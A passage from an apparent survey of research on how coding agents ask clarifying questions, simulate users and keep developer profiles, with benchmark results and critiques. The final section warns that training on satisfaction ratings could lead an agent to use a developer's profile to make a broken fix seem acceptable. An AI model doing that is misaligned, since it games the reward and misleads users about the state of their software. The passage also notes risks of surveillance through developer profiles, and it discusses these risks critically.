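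Removing the answerability reward eliminated nearly all of CLARITI's benefit. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. Their other results don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5 nano asked about 3.4 unanswerable questions per issue, twice as many as CLARITI without the reward, and still raised the share of issues solved to 29.6%. When trained by imitation alone, CLARITI asked a slightly higher share of answerable questions than the finished model but barely helped. The reward clearly improved CLARITI's questions, but possibly in ways that the answerability score doesn't measure.

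### When the original issue stands in for a person

Nobody asked real reporters these questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig acknowledge that a real user may know more or less than the original issue contains, and some of their examples show how the measure can mislead. In one, GPT-5 nano asked whether the Matplotlib problem also occurred with other backends, the components that draw the plots. The judge marked the question unanswerable because the original issue didn't cover it, but a reporter might find out by changing a setting and running the script again.

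The measure is least reliable for questions about the requester's preferences. One ticket concerned how Django, a framework for building websites, formats years in dates. GPT-5 nano asked how the program should handle years above 9999, and the judge marked this question unanswerable too. But a requester can have a preference without having written it down, or can form one when asked. The measure counts every question about an unwritten preference as unanswerable, so the reward discourages CLARITI from asking for information that an agent can't find in the code.

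The measure can also overestimate what people know. GPT-5 made the test issues by removing information that the original reporters had supplied, so the simulated reporter always has it. Real reporters may leave out a stack trace because they don't know how to get one. Kass and Finin's rule for interpreting omissions includes not knowing a fact as one reason a cooperative person might leave it out.

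Simulated requesters may also be too helpful. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) criticises earlier simulators, including the one in Ambig-SWE, because their designers often used hints to steer them towards the solution. Its own simulator reveals only the preferences needed to decide between readings. This makes the test fairer, but the test still assumes the requester has those preferences and can state them.

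### Imagining the reply before asking

CLARITI learned a general approach to asking questions. Other methods predict how the requester might reply to a particular question and use those predictions to decide whether it is worth asking.

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced IntentSim, which measures how much people might differ in what they mean by a request. A language model reads the request, writes one clarifying question, and answers it ten times as the user. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, and IntentSim calculates the entropy of the groups, which is 1 bit if the answers split evenly between two meanings. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards she won and 20% meant nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. For a sentence about a "trunk", they split 60 to 40 between part of a car and a storage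 box, which gives 0.97 bits. An agent with time for only one question should therefore ask about the trunk.

Zhang and Choi tested IntentSim on question answering, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on code. They mainly measured how often the method ranked a request that clarification would help above one that it would not. IntentSim scored between 0.50 and 0.63, where 0.50 is chance. It beat the other methods in four of six combinations of model and task, so imagined answers helped predict when to ask, but only slightly.

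IntentSim predicts how the people who send a given request divide among its possible meanings, so it would predict the same division for Ana's `copy` ticket and for Ben's. It also doesn't check whether the person knows the answer. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built doesn't check this either, because they assume in their model of the user that every question gets an answer.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) used simulated replies in training. They started with questions that different people had answered differently, and created one simulated user for each answer. For a question about football, for example, one user might mean soccer and another American football. Each user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. The clarifying question's score was the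 share of users who got the answer they expected. If asking a clarifying question scored the same as answering directly, training favoured the direct answer.

With Llama 3, this training raised the F1 score of the final answers from 31.5 to 36.5. Zhang and colleagues tested only short factual questions and left other tasks to future work. Their simulated users also receive the expected answer to the original question, which real users don't have, and use it to work out a reply. A simulated user told that the answer is the Holy Roman Empire could work out that the question must be about the 14th century, but the person who asked might not be able to. This training can therefore reward clarifying questions that real people can't answer.

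A related method has been tested on code. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B by having a language model play the user and continue each conversation for several turns. A response earned a high reward if the continuations led to a good final product, stayed short, and seemed engaging to a judge. This method predicts what the person would write next, including corrections and new requests as well as answers. The simulated user was meant to have changing needs and limited background knowledge, so the trained model could in principle learn to avoid questions that such a user can't answer.

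The best version passed 14.0% of BigCodeBench programming problems, compared with 11.0% for the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions. The gain is small, and because the reward covers whole conversations, we can't tell how much of it came from better questions. Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 people in which satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%, but the participants were writing documents, not asking for software.

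## Conversations with clients and developers during a project

A client who commissions a whole program seldom lists every requirement in the first message. Li and colleagues traced when the missing requirements emerged in the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, their test built from freelance jobs. On average, 69% of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time. Clients may have already had some of the later ones in mind and forgotten to mention them. They may have thought of others only after seeing a working version, so questions on the first day could not have revealed those.

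### Questioning the client before coding

Freelance projects can take months and clients may not be available throughout, so the agent in SWE-Clar finishes its conversation with a simulated client before it writes any code. Li and colleagues selected 100 jobs from 122 candidates, each with at least eight milestones and 20 messages, and left out design work that is hard to test objectively.

GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and is told to answer the question asked without volunteering unrelated rules. If the agent asks for the whole specification at once, the client tells it to choose a topic first. One copy of the agent then builds the software while the other answers questions about the requirements, 512 in all. A job passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.

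GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. The weakest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, passed 39%. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

Li and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models without any conversation, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | What the agent had | Jobs passed | Single requirements passed | Score on questions |
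|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No conversation | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Conversation | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No conversation | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Conversation | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

The share of jobs passed understates what the agents could do without a conversation because, as in HiL-Bench, a single miss fails the whole task. Luna met more than a third of the individual requirements without asking anything. The starter projects met none of them, so Luna must have worked them out from the request, the project files, or what it knew about that kind of software and the people who order it.

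The conversation added 43 points to Luna's pass rate, and the complete requirements added another 26. These gains measure the value of the client's information, but they don't show that Luna modelled the client, because it did best when it had a document to read and nobody to talk to. Some designers want people to write such documents so that the agent doesn't need to model them. Luna had to work out what to ask in the conversation, but it could have done that by knowing what software projects usually leave unspecified.

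The agents missed more requirements by not asking than by misunderstanding. When they chose to stop, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. Of those disclosed requirements, the agents answered 2.8% to 6.4% wrongly (5 to 14 requirements per model) and another 2.4% to 14.9% incompletely. Even the wrong answers may not all be misunderstandings, since an agent could understand a requirement and later lose track of it.

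The best agents also met many requirements that the client had never fully stated. Astra's software passed the tests for about 455 of the 512 requirements, but the client had fully disclosed only 249 hidden requirements to Astra. The other 200 or so must have come from the initial materials, partial answers, or Astra's own expectations. A population-level model of clients may have contributed a great deal, but the test can't separate its effect from that of reading the project files carefully.

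An agent can also understand what a client wants and still build the wrong thing. In one job, Luna correctly explained that a malformed history of records should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its program converted the input to a list before checking it. This turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so no error appeared. Across the nine models, 6% to 8% of all requirements had a correct answer but a failing program.

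### Requirements that arrive in pieces

When Li and colleagues let the same two models keep asking questions while coding, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also scored lower on the questions about what the client wanted. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up new answers with assumptions they had already built on, but did not test this explanation. Stronger models might cope better.

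In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty in combining scattered answers. They wrote a detailed requirements document for each of 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages, averaging 6,764 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and reduced each document to a vague brief of about 276 tokens. The agent has to rebuild the project from the brief and may ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user matches each question against prepared records and returns at most three of them, or a stock reply if none fits.

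GPT-5.5 recovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements this way, and its programs passed 37.2% of the test cases. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered fewer requirements (69.6%), but its programs passed slightly more test cases (38.2%). In an experiment on 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave six models the brief and every record at the start, so the agents had nothing left to ask. Four of the six still did worse than with the original document, which contained the same requirements in a coherent order, so better questions alone would not have closed the gap for those four.

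*SWE-INTERACT* uses a less forthcoming simulated developer, based on the most common type in a collection of real coding sessions. Its 75 tasks are adapted from three existing benchmarks. The developer is busy, writes short messages and doesn't want a long interview. If the agent asks for details before it has built anything, the developer usually tells it to look at the code and decide for itself. The developer inspects each version and then asks for one change at a time, until no requirements are left or the agent submits its work.

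The best models solved about half the tasks with full instructions and about a quarter when they had to work with this simulated developer. GPT-5.5 then labelled the causes of 287 failures. Programming mistakes and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the labels. Misreadings and bad assumptions accounted for 14%, and another 12% were for requirements that the tests checked but the developer had never mentioned. By this count, most failures had little to do with understanding the developer, although a language model assigned the labels and one failure could have several.

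In their first plans, written after a short opening message and a look at the code, some of the strongest models already covered more than 80% of the requirements. In one message, a developer asked for Open Library, an online book catalogue, to match imported authors by their identifiers on other sites and to "error on conflicts". GPT-5.5's plan listed four kinds of conflict and scored 96 out of 100, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19. The model that graded the plans was probably generous, and GPT-5.5 may have seen the catalogue's real code in training. Still, neither model had a profile of the developer, so whatever GPT-5.5 knew about the developer's wishes came from the message, the code and its training.

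A long list of early questions is also useless with this kind of developer. The agent should instead build a first version quickly and show it, as a programmer might for a client who can't describe the screen they want but can immediately see what is wrong with one. An agent could do this with everyone, and would need a role-level model only if some requesters preferred to answer questions first.

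### Counting how often the user has to correct the agent

A resolve rate doesn't measure how much work the requester had to do. Two agents may deliver the same program, one after a single message and the other after five complaints. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts such complaints in tasks rebuilt from real sessions between developers and coding agents.

Only 109 of the 11,260 recorded sessions qualified for the study. A session qualified only if it had several messages from the user, changed the code of a public project, and had a clear goal whose outcome a computer could check locally. Sessions in which the user had written most of the final change did not qualify.

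A recording can't simply be replayed to a new agent. If the original developer complained that the agent had edited the wrong file, the complaint makes no sense to an agent that edited the right one. A language model therefore plays the developer and decides after each of the agent's turns whether to speak. It has three sources of information:

- an analysis of the original session, with the developer's goals and the conditions that led to each message;
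- a summary of what the new agent has just done, including its changes to the code;
- a record of earlier turns and of what the simulated developer has already said.

By default it says nothing and lets the agent continue, but it can also ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or tell the agent to look at something outside the project. A second model then labels each message. An explicit correction counts as 1, and a nudge, such as a sceptical question, counts as 0.2, so three corrections and two nudges add up to 3.4.

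Another model grades the final code against a fixed list of weighted goals, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1. Each agent attempted every task twice.

| Model | Average pass rate | Passed both times | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
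| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Wu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.92 between pass rates and corrections, and conclude that stronger agents need less steering. Most of that correlation comes from the models at the top and bottom of the table. Among the four in the middle, the two with the higher pass rates needed slightly more corrections. The count also combines corrections of bugs with corrections of misunderstandings, so an agent that programs better will need fewer corrections even if it has no better idea of what the developer wants.

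The pass rates have a ceiling below 100%. The developers' own final code passed only 78% of the 93 tasks for which Wu and colleagues could extract it. About a third of the unmet goals were things a patch can't contain, such as explaining a change to the user. The simulated developer also conveyed only about 71% to 74% of what the original developers had asked for, by a weighted measure. An agent may therefore have lost points for not meeting requests it never received, unless it guessed them.

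Four annotators compared real and simulated developer sessions side by side and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing. The simulated messages evidently look natural, but it is harder to judge from a transcript whether the real developer would have objected to that piece of code at that moment.

### How often agents ask real users

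Companies that run coding agents can observe real requesters. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, it asked questions in 16.4% of turns on these tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

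Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stops and interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
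| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were openly about a vague request, but the largest group, in which the agent offered a choice between approaches, probably includes many more cases of ambiguity, such as an agent asking whether to repair a setting or retire it. In about a third of the stops, the agent lacked test results or access, which no understanding of the user would have supplied.

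Claude Code asks more often when tasks are harder, but these figures don't measure how well it asks. Anthropic notes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode affect the numbers. Almost a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections, which suggests that Claude Code missed some questions, but we don't know how many of those users it could have asked in time.

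Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, including which approach to take and what counted as finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude therefore made about 30% of the decisions about what to do. Some of these must have been guesses at what the user wanted, though users may also have been happy to leave them open.

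The requester's expertise also seems to matter. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user appeared to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Claude rated expertise partly by how precisely users gave directions and whether they corrected it, so the gap partly shows that clear instructions work better than vague ones. The finding fits the idea that an agent should treat novices differently by asking about the result they want rather than the method, but Anthropic did not test whether this would help.

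A typical session had about four exchanges, while most models in ICAE-Bench used about 12 of their 16 questions per project. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because building a whole program takes more questions than a small repair. But they are a reason to doubt that ordinary users would answer as many questions as simulated users do.

### What simulated users leave out

In SWE-Clar and ICAE-Bench, the simulated user knows every requirement from the first message, whereas a real client may still be working some of them out. For example, the real clients in the Upwork conversations may have arrived at their late requirements only after weeks of looking at prototypes. A simulated client can state those requirements on the first day, which makes asking early look more effective than it would be with a person.

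Simulated users also seldom change their minds. When a client on Upwork revised a requirement, Li and colleagues used only the final version. The tasks in ICAE-Bench have a fixed target, and the developer in *SWE-INTERACT* adds requirements but works towards a specification that never changes. In Anthropic's data on real use, 5% of interruptions were to change requirements. That figure leaves out people who waited for Claude to finish and then asked for something different, so it doesn't measure how often users reverse a decision.

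Most simulated users are patient as well. SWE-Clar sets no limit on the number of questions, and its client stays equally willing to answer throughout. *SWE-INTERACT* cites several studies warning that simulated users can be too cooperative and inflate an agent's success. Its own experiment modestly supports this warning. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks in about four exchanges with a neutral simulated user who explained the requirements when asked, and 22.7% in about seven with the busy developer. The difference is only five tasks out of 75, and one of the five models did slightly better with the busy developer.

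The language model behind the simulated user can matter as much as the character it plays:

| Agent | Solved with Opus 4.7 as the user | Solved with GPT-5.5 as the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.7% | 20.0% |

As a coding agent, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 with one simulated user and lower with the other. As a simulated user, GPT-5.5 inspected the code more often and gave more detailed criticism, so agents were more likely to receive every requirement before they finished. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Either way, a difference of a few points between agents is weak evidence of which would work better with people.

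### Why a questionnaire could do as well

An agent that programs well but has no particular insight into people could ask a fixed list of questions about each feature: how someone will run it, what its inputs and outputs are, what should happen when the input is empty or malformed, who is allowed to use it, and whether there are any exceptions. SWE-Clar's client answers truthfully regardless of why the agent asks. If this agent learns the same requirements as a more perceptive one, both start coding with the same information, and their scores can differ only because of how well they use it.

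Such a list would not be hard to write. Li and colleagues include something close to one in their instructions to the model that grades the answers, which has to check missing and empty values, boundaries, defaults, authorisation, failures and so on. They already instruct the agent to find out how the client will use the software and what its inputs and outputs are. They also discourage it from opening with a generic questionnaire, but the scoring doesn't penalise one, and the client requires only that the agent take one topic at a time. They did not test a fixed list, so it's unclear how close one would come to Astra's 67%. A fixed list might well miss a peculiar business rule that the client mentions only when asked about it directly.

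The questionnaire, like a fixed form for bug reports, would draw on its author's knowledge of people. If it did as well as the best agents, that would be consistent with the weak claim and count against the individual and mental-state claims for jobs of this kind. For now, a high score on SWE-Clar fits either explanation.

The questionnaire would fail on *SWE-INTERACT*, because its developer refuses to be interviewed. But a different fixed routine would work: build a draft, show it, make the requested change, and reread all the earlier messages before submitting. The developer has the same character in all 75 tasks, so an agent never has to work out what sort of person it is dealing with. *SWE-Journey* (2026) defines four types of user from real interactions. ToM-SWE, a system for remembering individual developers, goes further by giving its simulated users separate profiles.

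A test could distinguish agents that model the requester from agents that don't if the same question were useful with one requester and useless with another. Suppose a shop owner and a database engineer send the same request for a stock-keeping program, want different things, and will each answer three questions before losing patience. The engineer can say which records must stay consistent if the power fails. The shop owner can't, but she knows whether two assistants ever sell from the same shelf at once. A fixed list of three questions would probably include at least one that was useless with one of them. An agent that could tell from the first reply who the requester was could choose the other two questions to suit that person, and how much better it did than the fixed list would measure the benefit of recognising the requester.

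## Remembering one developer across sessions

An agent that has worked with a requester before could keep notes on her instead of having to recognise her from her first reply. Many coding agents keep none. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, lists five that treat every task as independent. One of them, the widely used open-source agent OpenHands, does load project instructions that users write by hand. If Dana tells such an agent on Monday that she refuses new dependencies and nobody writes this down, she has to say it again on Thursday.

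### How ToM-SWE keeps a profile

*TOM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a memory of the developer to OpenHands. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. One of the system's two agents writes the code, and the other keeps notes on the developer and gives advice, so the coding agent doesn't have to read a long history while it works. A designer can also restrict or remove the user model without changing the coding agent, which could matter for safety.

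The notes have three tiers:

- full records of past sessions;
- an analysis of each session, covering what the developer wanted, how they communicated and which coding practices they preferred;
- an overall profile that combines these analyses.

One sample profile describes a senior backend developer who wants concise messages, prefers questions at the start, always adds type annotations and writes tests first.

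Suppose Dana asks for a web scraper, a program that collects information from web pages, and doesn't say which Python library should fetch the pages. Two common choices are `requests` and `httpx`. ToM-SWE could handle her request like this:

1. The coding agent asks the user-modelling agent which library Dana would want, and sends it the session so far.
2. The user-modelling agent reads her overall profile. If the profile doesn't mention a library, the agent can search the other two tiers or open a particular file. By default it can take three such steps.
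3. It finds a session in which Dana asked for `httpx`, so it recommends `httpx` and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1.
4. The coding agent adds this advice to its context and writes the scraper.
5. After the session, the system saves the conversation. The user-modelling agent analyses it and updates the profile with anything new, such as that Dana wanted the scraper to pause between pages.

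This is an explicit model of an individual, but less clearly a model of Dana's mind. The sample files record goals, moods and preferences but have no place for a belief that might be false, so they are closer to what Gena calls ordinary user modelling. Some entries are also hardly specific to the individual. In one sample, a developer writes "Help me migrate the user data", and the analysis infers that they want to preserve the data's integrity, which nearly everyone who moves a database wants.

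*Towards Conversational Development Environments* (Gallaba, Arabat and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignMind, a system that applies theory of mind within a single conversation. It asks questions to find out why someone wants a program. For example, a person who asks for a website with each day's technology news may only want to keep up with the news, and a daily digest would also meet that need. A panel of three language models rated AlignMind's written requirements above those of a single model with a simple prompt. But AlignMind made 10.6 times as many model calls and used 30 times as many tokens. The panel also judged only the written requirements, not working software.

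### Results with and without the profile

To test ToM-SWE, Zhou and colleagues simulated users who had past sessions. They derived 15 developer profiles from 453 sessions collected from consenting OpenHands users. Each profile combines an interaction style with a set of coding preferences, and comes with 20 past sessions from one developer. GPT-5 edited the messages in these sessions to match the profile, for example by shortening the messages of a developer meant to be concise.

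The researchers then paired the profiles with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to make a "stateful" benchmark, in which information carries over between sessions. A simulated user turns each issue into a casual opening message, can see the full issue, and behaves according to the profile. The agent's code still has to pass the original hidden tests. Zhou and colleagues also tested the system on the shortened issues from Ambig-SWE, which have no history.

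The table gives the share of issues that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resolved.

| Test | Coding agent alone | With the user-modelling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issues, no history | 51.9% | 63.4% |
| Stateful benchmark, figures in the abstract | 18.1% | 59.7% |
| Stateful benchmark, figures in the introduction | 13.5% | 57.4% |

The last two rows give different figures for the same comparison, and the paper does not explain why. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists *TOM-SWE* with the figures from the abstract. The gain is more than 40 points in both rows.

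Another agent could search the old sessions but had no user-modelling agent to interpret them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, access to the old sessions lowered the resolve rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. This agent also did worse than ToM-SWE with every model, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent has to reason about past sessions to benefit from them. However, the user-modelling agent always ran on Sonnet 4, so ToM-SWE had help from a newer model when the coding agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This may explain part of its advantage in that comparison.

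Consulting Sonnet 4 for advice cost an average of $0.17 per session, about 16% of the coding agent's $1.08 average. With the much smaller GPT-5 nano as the adviser, the extra cost was $0.02, and the system resolved 38% of a sample of 100 issues, at least twice the coding agent's score on its own.

### Whether the profile reveals intent or keeps the user talking

The profile's benefit probably did not come from revealing what the requester wanted from the repair. The hidden tests check the project's original bug fix, and the profiles contain preferences such as rebasing instead of merging, cleaning up old branches and writing descriptive commit messages, none of which makes a repair to Django pass its tests. The 20 past sessions can't contain the missing details either, except by coincidence, because they come from an OpenHands user's work and the researchers paired them with somebody else's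 bug.

An agent can learn from the profile how to get answers. The simulated user knows the full issue, but some users stop cooperating if the agent asks in the wrong way. In one sample profile, the user wants all questions before work starts and won't answer any later. This user also usually answers only the first of several questions, in under 15 words. Users in eight of the 15 profiles want questions at the start, and users in eight give short answers. Only three profiles have neither trait.

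These preferences would put an agent at a disadvantage if it explores the code before asking questions, as the Sonnet models did in Ambig-SWE. A user who refuses questions after work has started would not answer them. An agent that has read the user's profile can avoid this by asking before it explores the code.

The scores fit this explanation. The coding agent's resolve rate was 34 to 38 points lower on the stateful benchmark than on the shortened issues, although the underlying bugs and tests were the same. ToM-SWE's was only 4 to 6 points lower, and this smaller drop accounts for most of its advantage on the stateful benchmark. Sonnet 4 on its own also did no better than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as one would expect if both lacked the same information. But the opening messages changed as well as the users' manners, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the loss came from refusals.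 A count of the questions that users answered for each agent would help.

In the first row of the table, the user-modelling agent added 11.5 points on issues with no history to learn from, so it can help without a profile. The intent agent in *Ask or Assume?* brought a similar gain without any information about the individual. A second agent that concentrates on what the user means seems to help even when the user is new.

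A fixed rule might do as well as the profile on the stateful benchmark. The agent could ask its questions before changing the code, one short question per message, with the most important first. This would satisfy the users who want early questions, and the others are comfortable with questions at any time. If an agent with this rule and no memory matched ToM-SWE, the profile would be unnecessary even in a benchmark built around profiles. The rule could fail, for instance, if impatient users tired of a series of short messages.

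Real developers may well prefer early questions, but few would leave their own bug unfixed because a question came late. They could also tell the agent their preference in one sentence. A profile is therefore probably more valuable in the benchmark than it would be with real developers.

A second measure does count personal taste, as the simulated user rates the whole session from 1 to 5. With Sonnet 4, the average was 2.57 for the coding agent alone, 3.09 with raw history and 3.62 with the user-modelling agent. The simulated user gave successful repairs lower ratings when the agent ignored a preferred typing style or left out a summary. These ratings are better evidence that ToM-SWE adapts to individuals, and they agreed closely with human judgement in a check of 30 sessions. Still, the simulated user rates sessions against the same profile that GPT-5 had written into the history, so the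 preferences that affected the ratings were there for the agent to find.

### Suggestions in daily work

Zhou and colleagues also gave ToM-SWE to 17 software developers, who used it for three weeks on their own work. In 209 sessions, the user-modelling agent made 174 suggestions. Developers accepted 74.1% of them unchanged and another 12.1% after changes, for a total of 86.2%. Acceptance was highest, at 92%, for questions about understanding code.

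Nobody in the study received suggestions from an agent without a profile, or from one with another developer's profile, so we can't tell how much of the 86% depended on knowing the person. Some suggestions would suit almost anyone, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping an edit small. Others sound more personal, such as refactoring code to follow "Linux development philosophy". Accepting a suggestion also takes little effort, and the study did not compare the quality of the finished software.

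The developers' comments suggest a more modest benefit. One said the system helped them write out rules that were already in their earlier conversations. This saves developers from repeating themselves, even if the agent could have learned the same rules by asking. In the researchers' review of 50 suggestions, the agent did best when a request left out some details but gave enough technical context. It did much worse when a developer asked for advice without any context, so knowledge of the person did not make up for missing information about the task.

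### Giving the agent another developer's profile

In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) made the comparison that the field study lacked. They used 206 recorded sessions from 13 developers and set aside about a fifth of each developer's sessions for testing. A language model used the remaining sessions to write a short instruction file about each developer's habits. It kept a rule only if the developer had expressed it in at least two sessions.

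The agent then received the developer's real opening message from a test session, and a simulated developer revealed the remaining requirements and gave feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the result out of 100. The researchers ran every session under four conditions: no file, the right developer's file, a randomly chosen other developer's file, and one file based on all 13 developers.

| Instruction file | Average score | Sessions in which the developer had to follow up |
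|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own | 67.6 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's | 67.8 | 27.6% |
| All developers' combined | 68.4 | 30.0% |

The developer's own file was no better than a stranger's. Only the combined file did significantly better than no file, and it scored the same when the researchers rebuilt it without the test developer's sessions. Its benefit must therefore have come from a population-level or role-level model, meaning advice that suits developers in general. None of the files reduced the share of sessions with follow-ups.

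A developer's own file did much better when at least six of their earlier sessions concerned related work. On those tasks it beat no file by 10.2 points, another developer's file by 8.9 and the combined file by 5.7. Huang and colleagues suggest that personalisation needs enough relevant history. But this result covers only 12 tasks, and on the three tasks with no related history, the developer's own file beat another developer's by 15 points, which shows how much chance can affect such small groups. Six sessions of related work could also teach the agent about the project, though the researchers tried to keep task-specific rules out of the files.

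The experiment is much smaller than Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, but it isolates the value of the individual profile far better. *VibeMemBench* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents' memory in general, comparing pairs of runs with the same task, agent, tools and budget that differ only in what the agent remembers. However, Huang and colleagues' developers each had their own tasks, so there may have been few cases where having the right file could make a difference.

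### Meeting personal wishes without a stored profile

An agent can also learn to adapt to whoever it is working with, without keeping a profile of each person. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the model Seed-OSS-36B with simulated users. The users' 20 preferences included getting no questions, getting questions only at the beginning, and getting them in JSON, a structured text format. The researchers used 12 of the preferences in training and kept out the other eight to see whether the agent could handle new ones.

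The agent's reward had three parts. The first rewarded it for finding the functions that needed to change. The second scored its questions. The agent gained 0.05 if the user could answer all of them from the full issue, but lost 0.1 for each question the user could not answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required extra work, such as inspecting the code. The third gave it 0.05 for following the user's stated preference and penalised violations.

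| Rewards used in training | Finding the right functions (F1) | Sessions with little effort for the user | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.6% | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4% | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Task and question effort | 55.5% | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three | 56.3% | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Adding the preference reward to the other two nearly doubled the share of preferences the agent followed, but improved its search for the right functions by less than a point. In this test, following the user's preferences and finding the problem in the code were largely separate skills. In ToM-SWE's benchmark, the two are linked because users who dislike the agent's approach withhold information.

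The trained agent also followed the eight new preferences better than a version trained without the preference reward. It had learned to adapt to stated preferences in general, so it did not need a lasting model of any individual to do this.

In one study, 33 people with programming experience gave the trained agent an average score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. They rated it almost as highly as GPT-5 even though it resolved 71% of their problems and GPT-5 resolved 85%. Some still complained of too many questions or generic ones. The participants could see the full issue and the correct fix, so they could answer questions that many real requesters could not.

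Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCodeBench*, directly test whether coding agents meet users' personal requirements. Their simulated users include a shop owner who can't install software, an analyst who isn't allowed to create database indexes and a student who needs an explanation. An agent passes only if its code works and it meets every personal requirement. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, passing 48% of a set of 100 tasks. The researchers looked for tasks that a reference agent could solve in their original form but failed once personal requirements were added, so the low scores partly reflect this selection.

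ToM-SWE's hidden tests don't check requirements like these. But the simulated users reveal them during the session, so an agent can pass by listening carefully. A stored profile would save the shop owner from explaining every time that she can't install anything, which could decide whether she keeps using the agent. The agent would still have no profile for her first session.

### Risks of a file about the developer

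Zhou and colleagues warn that others could misuse a profile of a developer's habits for manipulation or unauthorised surveillance. They recommend that developers know that the system is modelling them and consent to it. They state that they designed ToM-SWE to improve programming help, not for psychological profiling. Yet the *TOM-SWE* download page lists "LLM-powered psychological insights" among the software's features, and one of its prompts has a language model label each message with an emotion such as frustrated, confused or overwhelmed.

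Employers might be interested in such labels, but Huang and colleagues say that nobody should use developer profiles for employee surveillance or performance evaluation. They also point out that coding sessions may contain passwords and confidential business information even when the code is public, and that a profile can collect this material in one lasting file.

Zhou and colleagues propose running the user-modelling agent on the developer's own machine while the coding agent runs in the cloud. The raw history would then stay local, but the advice sent to the coding agent would still reveal some personal information, as in a recommendation to keep explanations short because Dana is impatient. Zhou and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to profiles, though this could make the advice less accurate.

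The satisfaction ratings show how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. With Sonnet 4, the simulated user was highly satisfied in 21.5% of the sessions where ToM-SWE had failed to fix the bug, compared with 8.8% for the coding agent alone. After one failed repair to Matplotlib, the simulated user praised a "precise fix with minimal back-and-forth". Some of this satisfaction may reflect real progress. But training an agent to maximise such ratings could teach it to use information about a developer to make a broken repair seem more acceptable. Sun and colleagues, who train agents with rewards from simulated users, also warn of manipulation and over-reliance.

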